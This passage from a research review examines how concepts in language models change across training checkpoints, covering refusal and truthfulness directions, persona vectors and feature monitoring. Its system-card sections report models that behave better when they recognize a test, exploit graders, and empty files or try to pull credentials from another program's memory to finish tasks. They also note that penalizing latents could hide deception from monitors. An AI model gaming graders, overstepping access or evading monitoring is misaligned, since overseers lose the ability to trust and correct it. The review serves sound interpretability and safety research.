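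Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Qwen and Llama became better at predicting ordinary web text, as they should if the constant signal is overfitting. Gemma became slightly worse at it, but replacing activations along other directions also disrupted that model.

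Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the signal, even with only one ordinary document for every ten about the planted fact. When there were equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. But some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well.

Ordinary post-training covers many subjects, so it should leave a much weaker constant signal. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared base models with their chat versions, and only a small one in models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace of narrow fine-tuning remained readable even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, where the difference also includes all the effects of chat training.

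This makes the success of *Delta-Crosscoder* less impressive, because its ten models belong to the same four types of organism. In the paper's own comparison, the average-difference method did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on false facts and misalignment, equally well on the hidden word, and better on the preference for cats. If an average can reveal the planted topic, finding that topic doesn't show that a crosscoder can track individual concepts. Repeating the test on models also trained on plenty of unrelated text would be more informative.

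Averaging also works poorly for finding a concept that has widened. Suppose the harm feature starts to activate on insults, which make up one token in a thousand of the test text. If the feature has direction v and activates with strength 1, the average difference is only 0.001v. If the feature also stops activating on burns, and burns are as common as insults, the average difference is zero.

### The missing test: a concept that gains cases

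In these studies, researchers planted a secret trigger, a false fact, a preference or a habit of giving bad advice. None of the researchers deliberately changed which cases an existing concept covers, and no published study seems to have planted such a change in a language model and checked which methods detect it. The closest is probably the simulation that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used to explain mirrored latents, but it didn't use a real language model. The persona feature in GPT-4o may have spread to new prompts, but nobody planted that spread.

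Linguists' tests of methods for detecting changes in word meaning are a useful precedent. *Time-Out* (2019) takes passages containing one word, replaces that word with another, and adds the altered passages to a collection of texts in steps of 25%, so the second word gradually acquires the first word's uses. Control words become equally frequent but keep their original contexts, so a method that responds only to frequency will wrongly report that their meanings changed.

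*Time-Out* chose words with related meanings because these are the hardest cases. Most other tests merged unrelated words, which makes the changes easier to detect than real ones, according to *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020). A test for language models should likewise extend the concept of harm to a related one, such as humiliation.

Researchers could start with a chat model that refuses to help injure people but agrees to write humiliating messages, then train separate copies of it further on different texts.

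| Added text | Correct verdict on the harm concept |
|---|---|
| News reports, court rulings and stories that treat humiliation as a harm | Same concept, more cases |
| The same, plus texts that treat minor burns as harmless | Same concept, different cases |
| The same humiliations, described only as embarrassing | No change |
| Humiliations and broken promises, grouped under an invented word | No change, but a new concept nearby |
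| Ordinary text only | No change |

None of the text should mention requests or refusals, because training the model directly to refuse humiliating requests might attach refusal to its existing concept of humiliation and leave its concept of harm unchanged. Researchers could also use this design to see whether the model's values follow its concepts. If the first copy starts declining to write humiliating messages and the third does not, refusal has probably spread along with the concept of harm. Every copy would also need to train on at least as much ordinary text as planted text, to avoid the constant signal that makes narrow fine-tuning so readable.

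The researchers would then need to confirm that the change took hold. They could ask each copy whether new examples of humiliation are harmful, with a pass mark set in advance. But a model could learn a separate rule for answering "yes". To check for this, they could compute a harm direction in each copy using only injuries, then ablate it. If the first copy then stops judging humiliation to be harmful, that judgment depends on the same direction as its concept of injury. If only its judgments about injuries change, the training planted something other than a wider concept of harm.

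Varying the amount of planted text would show how large a shift must be for each method to detect it. Matching features by correlation would probably miss even the largest shift. If humiliation and injury are rare and equally common in the test text, a harm feature that went from covering one to covering both at full strength would still correlate at about 0.71 with its old activation pattern, well above the usual matching threshold of 0.5. A fixed dictionary might show amplification for both the widened concept and the invented one, and a BatchTopK crosscoder might hide the change in a shared latent.

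Researchers would need several training runs of each method per copy to separate real changes from the usual disagreement between dictionaries. The children's-story replication took less than an hour on one graphics card, but a model that small probably has no useful concept of harm and has never learned to refuse. Gemma 2 2B would be a better starting point because it is still small and researchers have already trained crosscoders on it.

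## Truthfulness, refusal and persona directions carried between checkpoints

Researchers who already know which concept they want to follow can do without a dictionary. They label examples of the concept, compute a direction from them at one checkpoint, and test whether that direction still works at another. As described earlier, a truthfulness direction is the average activation over a set T of true statements minus the average over a set F of false ones:

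t = (1/|T|) Σ_{s in T} h(s) − (1/|F|) Σ_{s in F} h(s)

where h(s) is the activation for statement s at a chosen layer and token. This is a difference of means.

Transfer from checkpoint A to checkpoint B can be tested by using A's direction either as a probe on B or to steer B. The probe classifies a statement by the component of its activation at B along that direction. Both tests compare A's direction with B's own, computed from the same examples.

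If the probe transfers, B's activations still differ along the old direction between the kinds of example the researchers labeled, but B may not use that difference. If steering transfers, B's later layers still respond to the old direction, though B might never activate it unaided. Even within one model, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered it, in all six combinations of model and concept at the paper's main layer.

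A failed transfer is harder to interpret, since the direction may only have rotated.

### Truthfulness transfers, and refusal mostly does not

The fullest comparison of this kind is *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that followed features through reinforcement learning. It uses the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, plus a version of each fine-tuned only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

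For truthfulness, they used six sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India." They computed each direction from five sets and tested it on the sixth. They scored steering by how far it moved the model from answering "TRUE" to answering "FALSE", or the reverse. If P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and P̃ is the same quantity after steering, the effect is

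(P̃ − P)/(1 − P)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain of the opposite answer. The table gives their results for Llama Instruct.

| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
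| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own, and the two directions had high cosine similarity. Results for the Llama SFT model and for Mistral Instruct were similar. The Mistral SFT model classified these statements no better than chance, so Du and colleagues left it out.

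For refusal, they added small Qwen and Gemma models to the comparison. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones at every layer and token position, and kept the most effective direction for each model. They then added each direction to the activations on harmless requests, which should cause refusals, and ablated it on harmful requests, which should prevent refusals. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

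| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Own direction added | Base direction added | Refusals of harmful requests | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 87% |

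Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. Most of the results in their table support this, but the evidence is less uniform than for truthfulness. For example, ablating the base direction in Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as much as ablating Qwen's own direction. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model.

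Token position also confounds the Llama comparison. The most effective direction came from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. Directions from different positions could differ even if post-training had changed nothing. Gemma provides the cleanest evidence that refusal does not transfer, because both directions came from the same layer and the last token, although the base model received its requests in a slightly different template.

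The SFT model's direction worked much better in the Instruct model, where adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Meta trained the Instruct model and a different developer trained the SFT model, each separately from the same base model, so the result suggests that different post-training recipes can lead to similar refusal directions.

### Why the two might differ

The simplest explanation is that representing truth helps a model more during pretraining than representing refusal does. Distinguishing true statements from false ones makes most text easier to predict, whereas few documents contain an assistant declining a request. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests.

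Another possible explanation is that the base model's "refusal direction" is closer to a harm direction. Researchers compute it from requests labeled harmful or harmless, but name it after the model's behavior. In a base model that rarely refuses, the difference of means probably captures mostly the subject matter of the requests, while in an Instruct model it also captures the decision to refuse. If so, the base model's direction could fail to cause refusals even if the concept of harm had not changed.

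Token position could also affect how well a direction transfers. Du and colleagues computed the truthfulness direction at the end of the statement, but the refusal direction near the end of the whole prompt, where chat models seem to store much of the information they have derived about a request. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared such positions in six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes for whether a person or an AI had written a text. The measure was d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Using a probe from the other checkpoint lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when applied at the tokens of the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network when applied at the last token of the prompt. For probes of other judgments, including truth, the drop at that last token was mostly between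 0.5 and 1.1. Truthfulness might therefore have transferred less well if Du and colleagues had measured it where the model forms its answer.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked moral and refusal directions through the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage. The moral directions came from three datasets that contrast moral with neutral text. Their cosine similarity to the final pretraining version rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees (cosine 0.757), and later stages hardly changed them. The refusal direction after post-training had a cosine of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, slightly more than chance would produce.

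Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, which exaggerates the difference because the 0.999 covers only pretraining. The base model's refusal direction was also very stable late in pretraining, when its cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1. The fair comparison is between 0.155 and 0.757, which both cover post-training. This gap is still large, and noise in the estimates does not explain it, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

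A model may also have more than one refusal direction. Gemma's chat version has separate latents for dangerous instructions and stereotypes, and a difference of means would average over them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a training method meant to give models several refusal directions. In the final checkpoints of three models, four to six of the directions found during training could each still make the model refuse many harmless requests. So if one direction fails to transfer, another may still have survived.

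### A truth direction that came to cover different cases

The truthfulness transfer tests used only affirmative statements, so they do not show whether the results hold for negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though it names the right country.

Laubrock tested negated statements in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B. A probe trained on simple geographic statements in the base model put the negated statements on the wrong side, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way put them on the correct side, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. The models' own answers about these statements also improved, from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus.

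Testing only the simple statements would have shown a reliable truth direction at both checkpoints, even though what the labels identified as "truth" had come to apply to different cases. The planted tests did not include this kind of change, though the training here was not designed to produce it.

It is less clear whether any single feature migrated. A probe that Laubrock trained directly on negated statements classified them perfectly even in the base models, so those models may have had one feature for "these things belong together" and another for "this statement is true". The two features coincide on the simple statements, so a probe trained on those might capture the first feature at one checkpoint and more of the second at the next. Laubrock also did not test whether the base models' answers to individual statements followed the faulty direction.

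### Moral directions before and after post-training

Work on moral concepts points to a similar mixture of stability and change. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 200 short scenarios, then checked whether it separated Reddit posts that people had labeled with that concern from other posts.

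All five directions worked to some degree in all seven base models, so the models did not need post-training to acquire them. Post-training made care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral 7B, but it made all five concerns harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues also found that post-training changed how strongly a given amount of steering affected answers to a moral questionnaire. The measured effect rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral, while the Qwen models became two to four times less responsive.

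These comparisons appear to use a new direction for each model. They show that both models can separate the labeled cases, but not that the old direction would still work in the new model. Du and colleagues' transfer test would be a useful addition.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine what lay behind the directions. In Llama Instruct, the features most aligned with care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. A labeled direction can therefore turn without any feature turning. Suppose that care is the sum of p for physical suffering and q for emotional distress, where p and q are perpendicular and have length 1. If training makes the first feature three times as strong, the care direction changes from p + q to 3p + q. The cosine between them is

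4/(√2 × √10) = 0.89

which is a turn of about 27 degrees, although both features still point the same way and fire on the same cases. Part of the 40-degree turn in OLMo-3's moral directions could have a similar cause.

Perfect probe accuracy is weak evidence that such a concept has stayed the same. Moral probes on OLMo-3 were 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson examined, including those on either side of the turn. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes a second metric for pretraining checkpoints to address this problem. Harder tasks leave more room for differences. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) explained at most 26% of the variance in people's ratings of a text on ten moral dimensions. Base and post-trained models still showed similar patterns across layers.

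### Persona vectors

Persona vectors apply the difference of means to character traits. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it, and subtract the mean activations on the second set of answers from the mean on the first. They choose the trait before computing the vector, whereas the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o came from a dictionary and was named afterwards.

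Chen and colleagues developed the persona vector method in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. To predict a change, researchers measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model's average activation along a trait's vector.

Later work suggests that this prediction works much better for some traits than for others. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether these vectors could identify behaviors in models' answers. The impoliteness vector ranked a contemptuous answer above a respectful one 98% of the time. The sycophancy vector was correct only 57% of the time in distinguishing answers that challenged the user from those that didn't, where chance is 50%.

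The size of a shift also depends on which model processes the text. If y_A and y_B are the answers of the original and fine-tuned models, and h_A and h_B are the average activations that each model computes for an answer, the total change is

h_B(y_B) − h_A(y_A) = [h_A(y_B) − h_A(y_A)] + [h_B(y_B) − h_A(y_B)]

The first bracket measures how the answers changed, using only the original model. The second measures how differently the two models represent the same answer. In one fine-tuned model, the shift along a direction for the assistant's usual character was −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the answers and −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did. Most of the shift was therefore in how the fine-tuned model represented the answers, and reporting only the −0.63 could wrongly suggest that the answers themselves had become much less like an assistant's.

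Some of that internal shift may be unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different trait, and measured how their activations moved on 50 neutral prompts. A single direction common to all 24 accounted for about half the length of each shift. Once the researchers removed it, the shifts for traits that led to opposite behavior, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. A shift along a persona vector could therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general. Subtracting the average shift across several unrelated fine-tuning runs would help correct for this.

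*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, so a shift that looks like a change of character might also change which requests the model refuses.

### Persona vectors from early in pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) examines how early persona directions form. It tracks the directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a character, so the researchers gave them a description of someone called Alex and a situation to continue. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the trait.

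Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The early vectors could also steer the final Instruct model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining. The facets of each persona that the vectors captured also shifted during training, so a vector for evil can still work while the kind of evil it represents changes.

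These results seem to conflict with the transplant experiment on Pythia-160M, in which old decoder vectors were about as harmful as having no latents at all, but those vectors came from a step when Pythia had seen only about 2 billion tokens. Success is also measured differently in the two cases. Prediction loss rises if a restored direction is slightly wrong, while steering adds a large vector and succeeds if the answers show more of the trait. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 still has 30% of its length along the final direction, which might be enough for steering to work. Steering separately with that component and with the rest of the vector, at matched strengths, would show which part has the effect.

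Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits its persona directions from pretraining. Steering alone can't establish this. A stronger test would be to ablate a vector from an earlier checkpoint in a later one that already shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) provides some evidence that persona vectors also transfer between fine-tuned models. It reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned variant worked in a model from which the usual method could extract none, but leaves open whether the overall arrangement of traits survives fine-tuning.

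### When expressed values change

A model's outputs also show how its values develop. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance, and drift as the change in that average between two checkpoints.

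Supervised fine-tuning usually set the models' stances, often very early. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

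The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favor one of two answers to the same prompt. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changed the stances much, though their figures include some exceptions. On climate change, one algorithm raised the probability of support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had on immigration. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, an algorithm called DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53.

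A model's stance can change without its concepts changing, so this need not be connected to OLMo-3, whose moral directions also turned during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable. WildChat's answers came from a model that tended to avoid taking sides, so a model trained on them might learn to do the same. The timing also depends on what researchers measure. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests on OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, while the effect for evil and sycophancy weakened during DPO.

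Training can change a model's apparent character even when the data contains nothing objectionable. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on tasks such as school mathematics, using the same model and training settings, and then tested the models with questions designed to reveal narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The answers changed little at first, but by 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting (which requests bad behavior in some training prompts) gave more answers typical of these traits.

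Two other objectives produced no statistically significant drift. One penalizes the model for departing from its original output probabilities. The other, ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. DPO also used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the pairs alone can't explain ORPO's stability.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured only behavior. Applying persona vectors to their checkpoints could show whether the stable models also stayed the same internally or changed in ways the questions did not detect. The direction of any internal change would matter more than its size, because Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that the size of representation drift does not track loss of safety.

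### How the labels can decide the verdict

A labeled direction is easier to interpret than a latent because researchers choose the concept in advance, but they also choose which cases belong to it. In the ten-input example, the harm feature keeps its direction v, but it covers only the four injuries at checkpoint A and also covers the two insults at checkpoint B. Suppose the researchers compute a direction at A and use it as a probe at both checkpoints, counting an input as harmful if its component along v is above 0.5.

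| Label for insults | Length of the difference of means, A to B | Probe accuracy at A | Probe accuracy at B | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 to 1 | 100% | 100% | Nothing has changed |
| Harmful | 0.67 to 1 | 80% | 100% | The model has become better at recognizing harm |
| Harmless | 1 to 0.67 | 100% | 80% | The model has become worse at recognizing harm |

In every row, the model changes in the same way and the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' directions is 1. The three conclusions differ only because the researchers disagree about insults or did not consider them.

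Laubrock's negated statements suggest a better design. As in the planted test proposed earlier, the researchers could compute a harm direction from injuries alone and hold out disputed cases such as humiliation. At each checkpoint, they would record where these cases fall between injuries and harmless requests, without scoring any position as correct. They would also recompute the direction each time, to distinguish how much the cases had moved from how much the direction had rotated.

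This design can find changes only in cases that someone thought to include. If training gives a model a new concept that the researchers have no examples of, they would need a dictionary to find it.

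## Developers' comparisons of features in production models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models or from fine-tuning done as an experiment. Developers can also apply a dictionary to checkpoints of a model they are about to release. Anthropic has published several such comparisons in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its new models.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scenarios that look fake

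For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers compared a snapshot from early in post-training with the final model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They averaged each latent's activation over the tokens in eight sets of prompts and looked for the largest changes. Four sets tempted the model to misbehave. Three of these concerned blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes, and the fourth contained varied synthetic "honeypots". The other sets tested sycophancy, asked for the model's opinions, or served as controls.

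The table gives the ranks of six latents among the ten that grew most on each set. A dash means the latent was not in the top ten.

| Latent's label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Sycophancy | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – | – |
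| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 | – | – |

The first four latents could all help a model recognize an artificial test. Together they account for 10 of the 40 top-ten places on the misbehavior sets and none of the 20 on the sycophancy and chat sets. Few latents changed much on ordinary pretraining documents.

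The honeypot result is the most informative because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. On the other sets, they included the model's answers, so the latents might have been activating on the model's remarks about being tested.

Anthropic suggests that the model could already recognize tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more salient, which would be amplification of an existing concept. But the latent may instead fire on more tokens without changing its meaning, as the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o may have done. The honeypots are fabricated, so a concept of fake content may have come to apply to more fake content. They also closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the model may have learned to recognize that family of scenarios. Running both snapshots on genuine company emails about similar events would help distinguish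 these explanations.

In the last two rows, the latents' labels seem not to match the scenarios. A latent labeled as sexual roleplay grew more than any other on scenarios about financial crimes, and one labeled as harmful instructions grew on honeypots that mostly test how the model uses its tools. The first latent may have spread to roleplay in general and the second to other kinds of harm, which would be the widening described in the running example. Alternatively, the labels may have been too narrow from the start.

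Some latents became less active on the honeypot evaluations, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign of better alignment. The decline is encouraging, but a fixed dictionary would also show it if the model had started to represent such personas in a direction the dictionary lacked.

### The same directions at two snapshots

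To find out whether recognizing a test affected behavior, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were latents, including the first four in the table, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and another describing a conversation. On 100 honeypots, the unsteered final model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said that it was being tested. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it say this less often. Some directions also produced misaligned actions, on up to 8–9% of prompts, while ten random latents applied at the same strength produced none.

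In a separate test, the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" when the "fake or suspicious content" latent was inhibited, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Some of the model's good behavior seems to have depended on the scenario looking fake. The latent is therefore value-relevant, although its label doesn't refer to harm or honesty.

Inhibition raised misbehavior to a few percent on research sabotage and had no effect on financial crimes. On the honeypots, even the highest misbehavior rate was below the roughly 11% measured for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

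The researchers then repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot. Inhibiting the same kinds of representation raised misbehavior more than it had in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. This comes close to intervening on the same concept at two checkpoints and comparing the results, which most studies of changing features don't do.

Anthropic concluded that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to recognizing tests, which seems plausible. If several independent factors lead the final model to decline, removing one should have less effect, even if that one works as before. The earlier snapshot also misbehaved occasionally without any steering, so less steering may have been enough to make it misbehave more often. A difference in the effect of steering between two checkpoints therefore doesn't establish that the feature itself has changed.

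Recognition also explains little of the ordinary variation in behavior. Among 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, the researchers examined those in which the model never mentioned a test. In these responses, the activity of the four latents predicted misalignment only weakly, though better than chance.

The equivalent comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is much less detailed. Researchers hand-picked interesting latents from those that changed most between several post-training checkpoints, and published examples without the size of the changes. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, and latents for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests of misbehavior. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of evaluation, yet the finished model showed less unprompted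 spiritual behavior than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These two findings don't conflict, because the first compares post-training checkpoints and the second compares finished models, but a more active feature does not necessarily produce more of the matching behavior.

### Watching features during reinforcement learning

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to monitor latents on a large scale during training. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. They flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the worst of the rest.

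In one episode, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this workaround.

Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. This could happen inside the model in at least two ways. The guilt feature might stop activating on workarounds, which would mean the concept had narrowed. Or it might still activate on them but no longer restrain the model, which would mean the concept covered the same cases but played a different role. Monitoring could detect the first change as a drop in flags, though researchers might mistake this for better behavior. It would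 miss the second unless someone also tested the feature's effects.

The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never used the activations as a training signal. Penalizing a model whenever a deception latent fires could teach it to represent deception in some other direction. The latent would then stop firing even though the model still represented deception, which would mislead anyone tracking the feature over time.

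### Features that can both encourage and prevent an action

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to complete a task. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

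Anthropic found that moderate positive steering, which adds this latent's direction, strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Negative steering also suppressed the search, but in that case the model never considered the memory trick and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate positive steering made a misaligned action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

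The researchers think that such features both represent the forbidden action, which makes it easier to think of, and carry a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal once it is strong enough. To support this, they compared the risky-code latent with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because the top three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length.

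A dual role complicates any comparison between checkpoints. As a simple model, suppose that steering with strength α changes the tendency to act by

T(α) = α − 3 max(0, α − θ)

The first term represents the greater salience of the idea, and the second represents an aversion that begins above a threshold θ. If θ = 1, then T(1) = 1 and T(2) = −1, so weak steering encourages the action and strong steering prevents it. Suppose post-training raises θ to 1.5. T(1) is still 1, but T(2) is now 0.5. A researcher who tested only α = 2 would report that the feature had switched from preventing the action to encouraging it, while one who tested only α = 1 would report no change. Researchers would need to measure the whole curve at both checkpoints to see that the aversion now begins at a higher steering strength.

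A harm feature could easily contribute to both refusal and compliance. A model must represent poisoning to refuse a request for poison, and the same representation could also help it write the recipe.

### Changed effects under an unchanged label

Anthropic also studied how post-training had changed the model's misbehavior. Researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something wrong, cut them off just before the action, and had the base model and the final model each continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the base model, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. Because the transcripts all came from failures of post-trained models, the selection may have exaggerated the increases, which makes the decreases more surprising.

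They could not trace these shifts to particular features, partly because "the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training". They also found no clear relationship between a latent's effect under steering and how much its activation had changed. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had directly rewarded the behavior.

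This is the most direct statement in the system cards that a feature's role can change while its label stays the same. If adding the same decoder vector has different effects at early and late snapshots, the downstream layers must have changed how they respond to it. Neither the latent's label nor its activity would reveal this change.

To see why activity alone is not enough, suppose that a latent's contribution to a behavior is its activity m times its effect per unit of activity, s. Between two checkpoints, the contribution changes by

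s Δm + m Δs + Δm Δs

If a feature's activity doubles from 1 to 2 while its effect per unit halves from 0.6 to 0.3, its contribution stays at 0.6. The feature would still look amplified in a comparison of activations.

However, Anthropic's sentence includes no specific latents or effect sizes, so "often" could mean a small weakening in many features or a reversal in a few. A less interesting explanation is that the features' directions merely rotated. Researchers could check this by recomputing each direction at every snapshot and steering with the old and new versions. A threshold may also have shifted, as in the simple model above, and that would matter for the model's values.

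Comparing activations on matched text was more informative for some labeled directions. Directions for emotions were about equally active in the base and final models, but directions for rigorous and careful character traits were more active in the final model. Steering an early version toward these traits made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while steering it toward calm and relaxed emotions had the opposite effect. Post-training may therefore have made the model more likely to deliberate before acting, although destructive actions declined only modestly.

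### A change that the dictionary missed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, is the most recent card with detailed evidence of change during training. The evidence concerns "grader awareness", the model's representation that something will score its work. This awareness can be passive, or the model can adjust its work to please the grader.

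Researchers measured the model's awareness of a grader mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short description in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens per transcript and had a model judge whether the descriptions mentioned a grader. Because such descriptions can be hallucinated, they compared them with directions computed from contrasting prompts, and the two methods broadly agreed. In coding tasks where the model had an opportunity to exploit a grader, both passive and exploitative awareness increased over successive snapshots, but passive awareness increased more.

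Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but did not find it. It suggests that the autoencoders may have no suitable latents, or that the procedure for interpreting latents was inadequate, since the concept is a complex combination of others. A researcher who relied on the autoencoders alone would have missed a change that two other methods detected.

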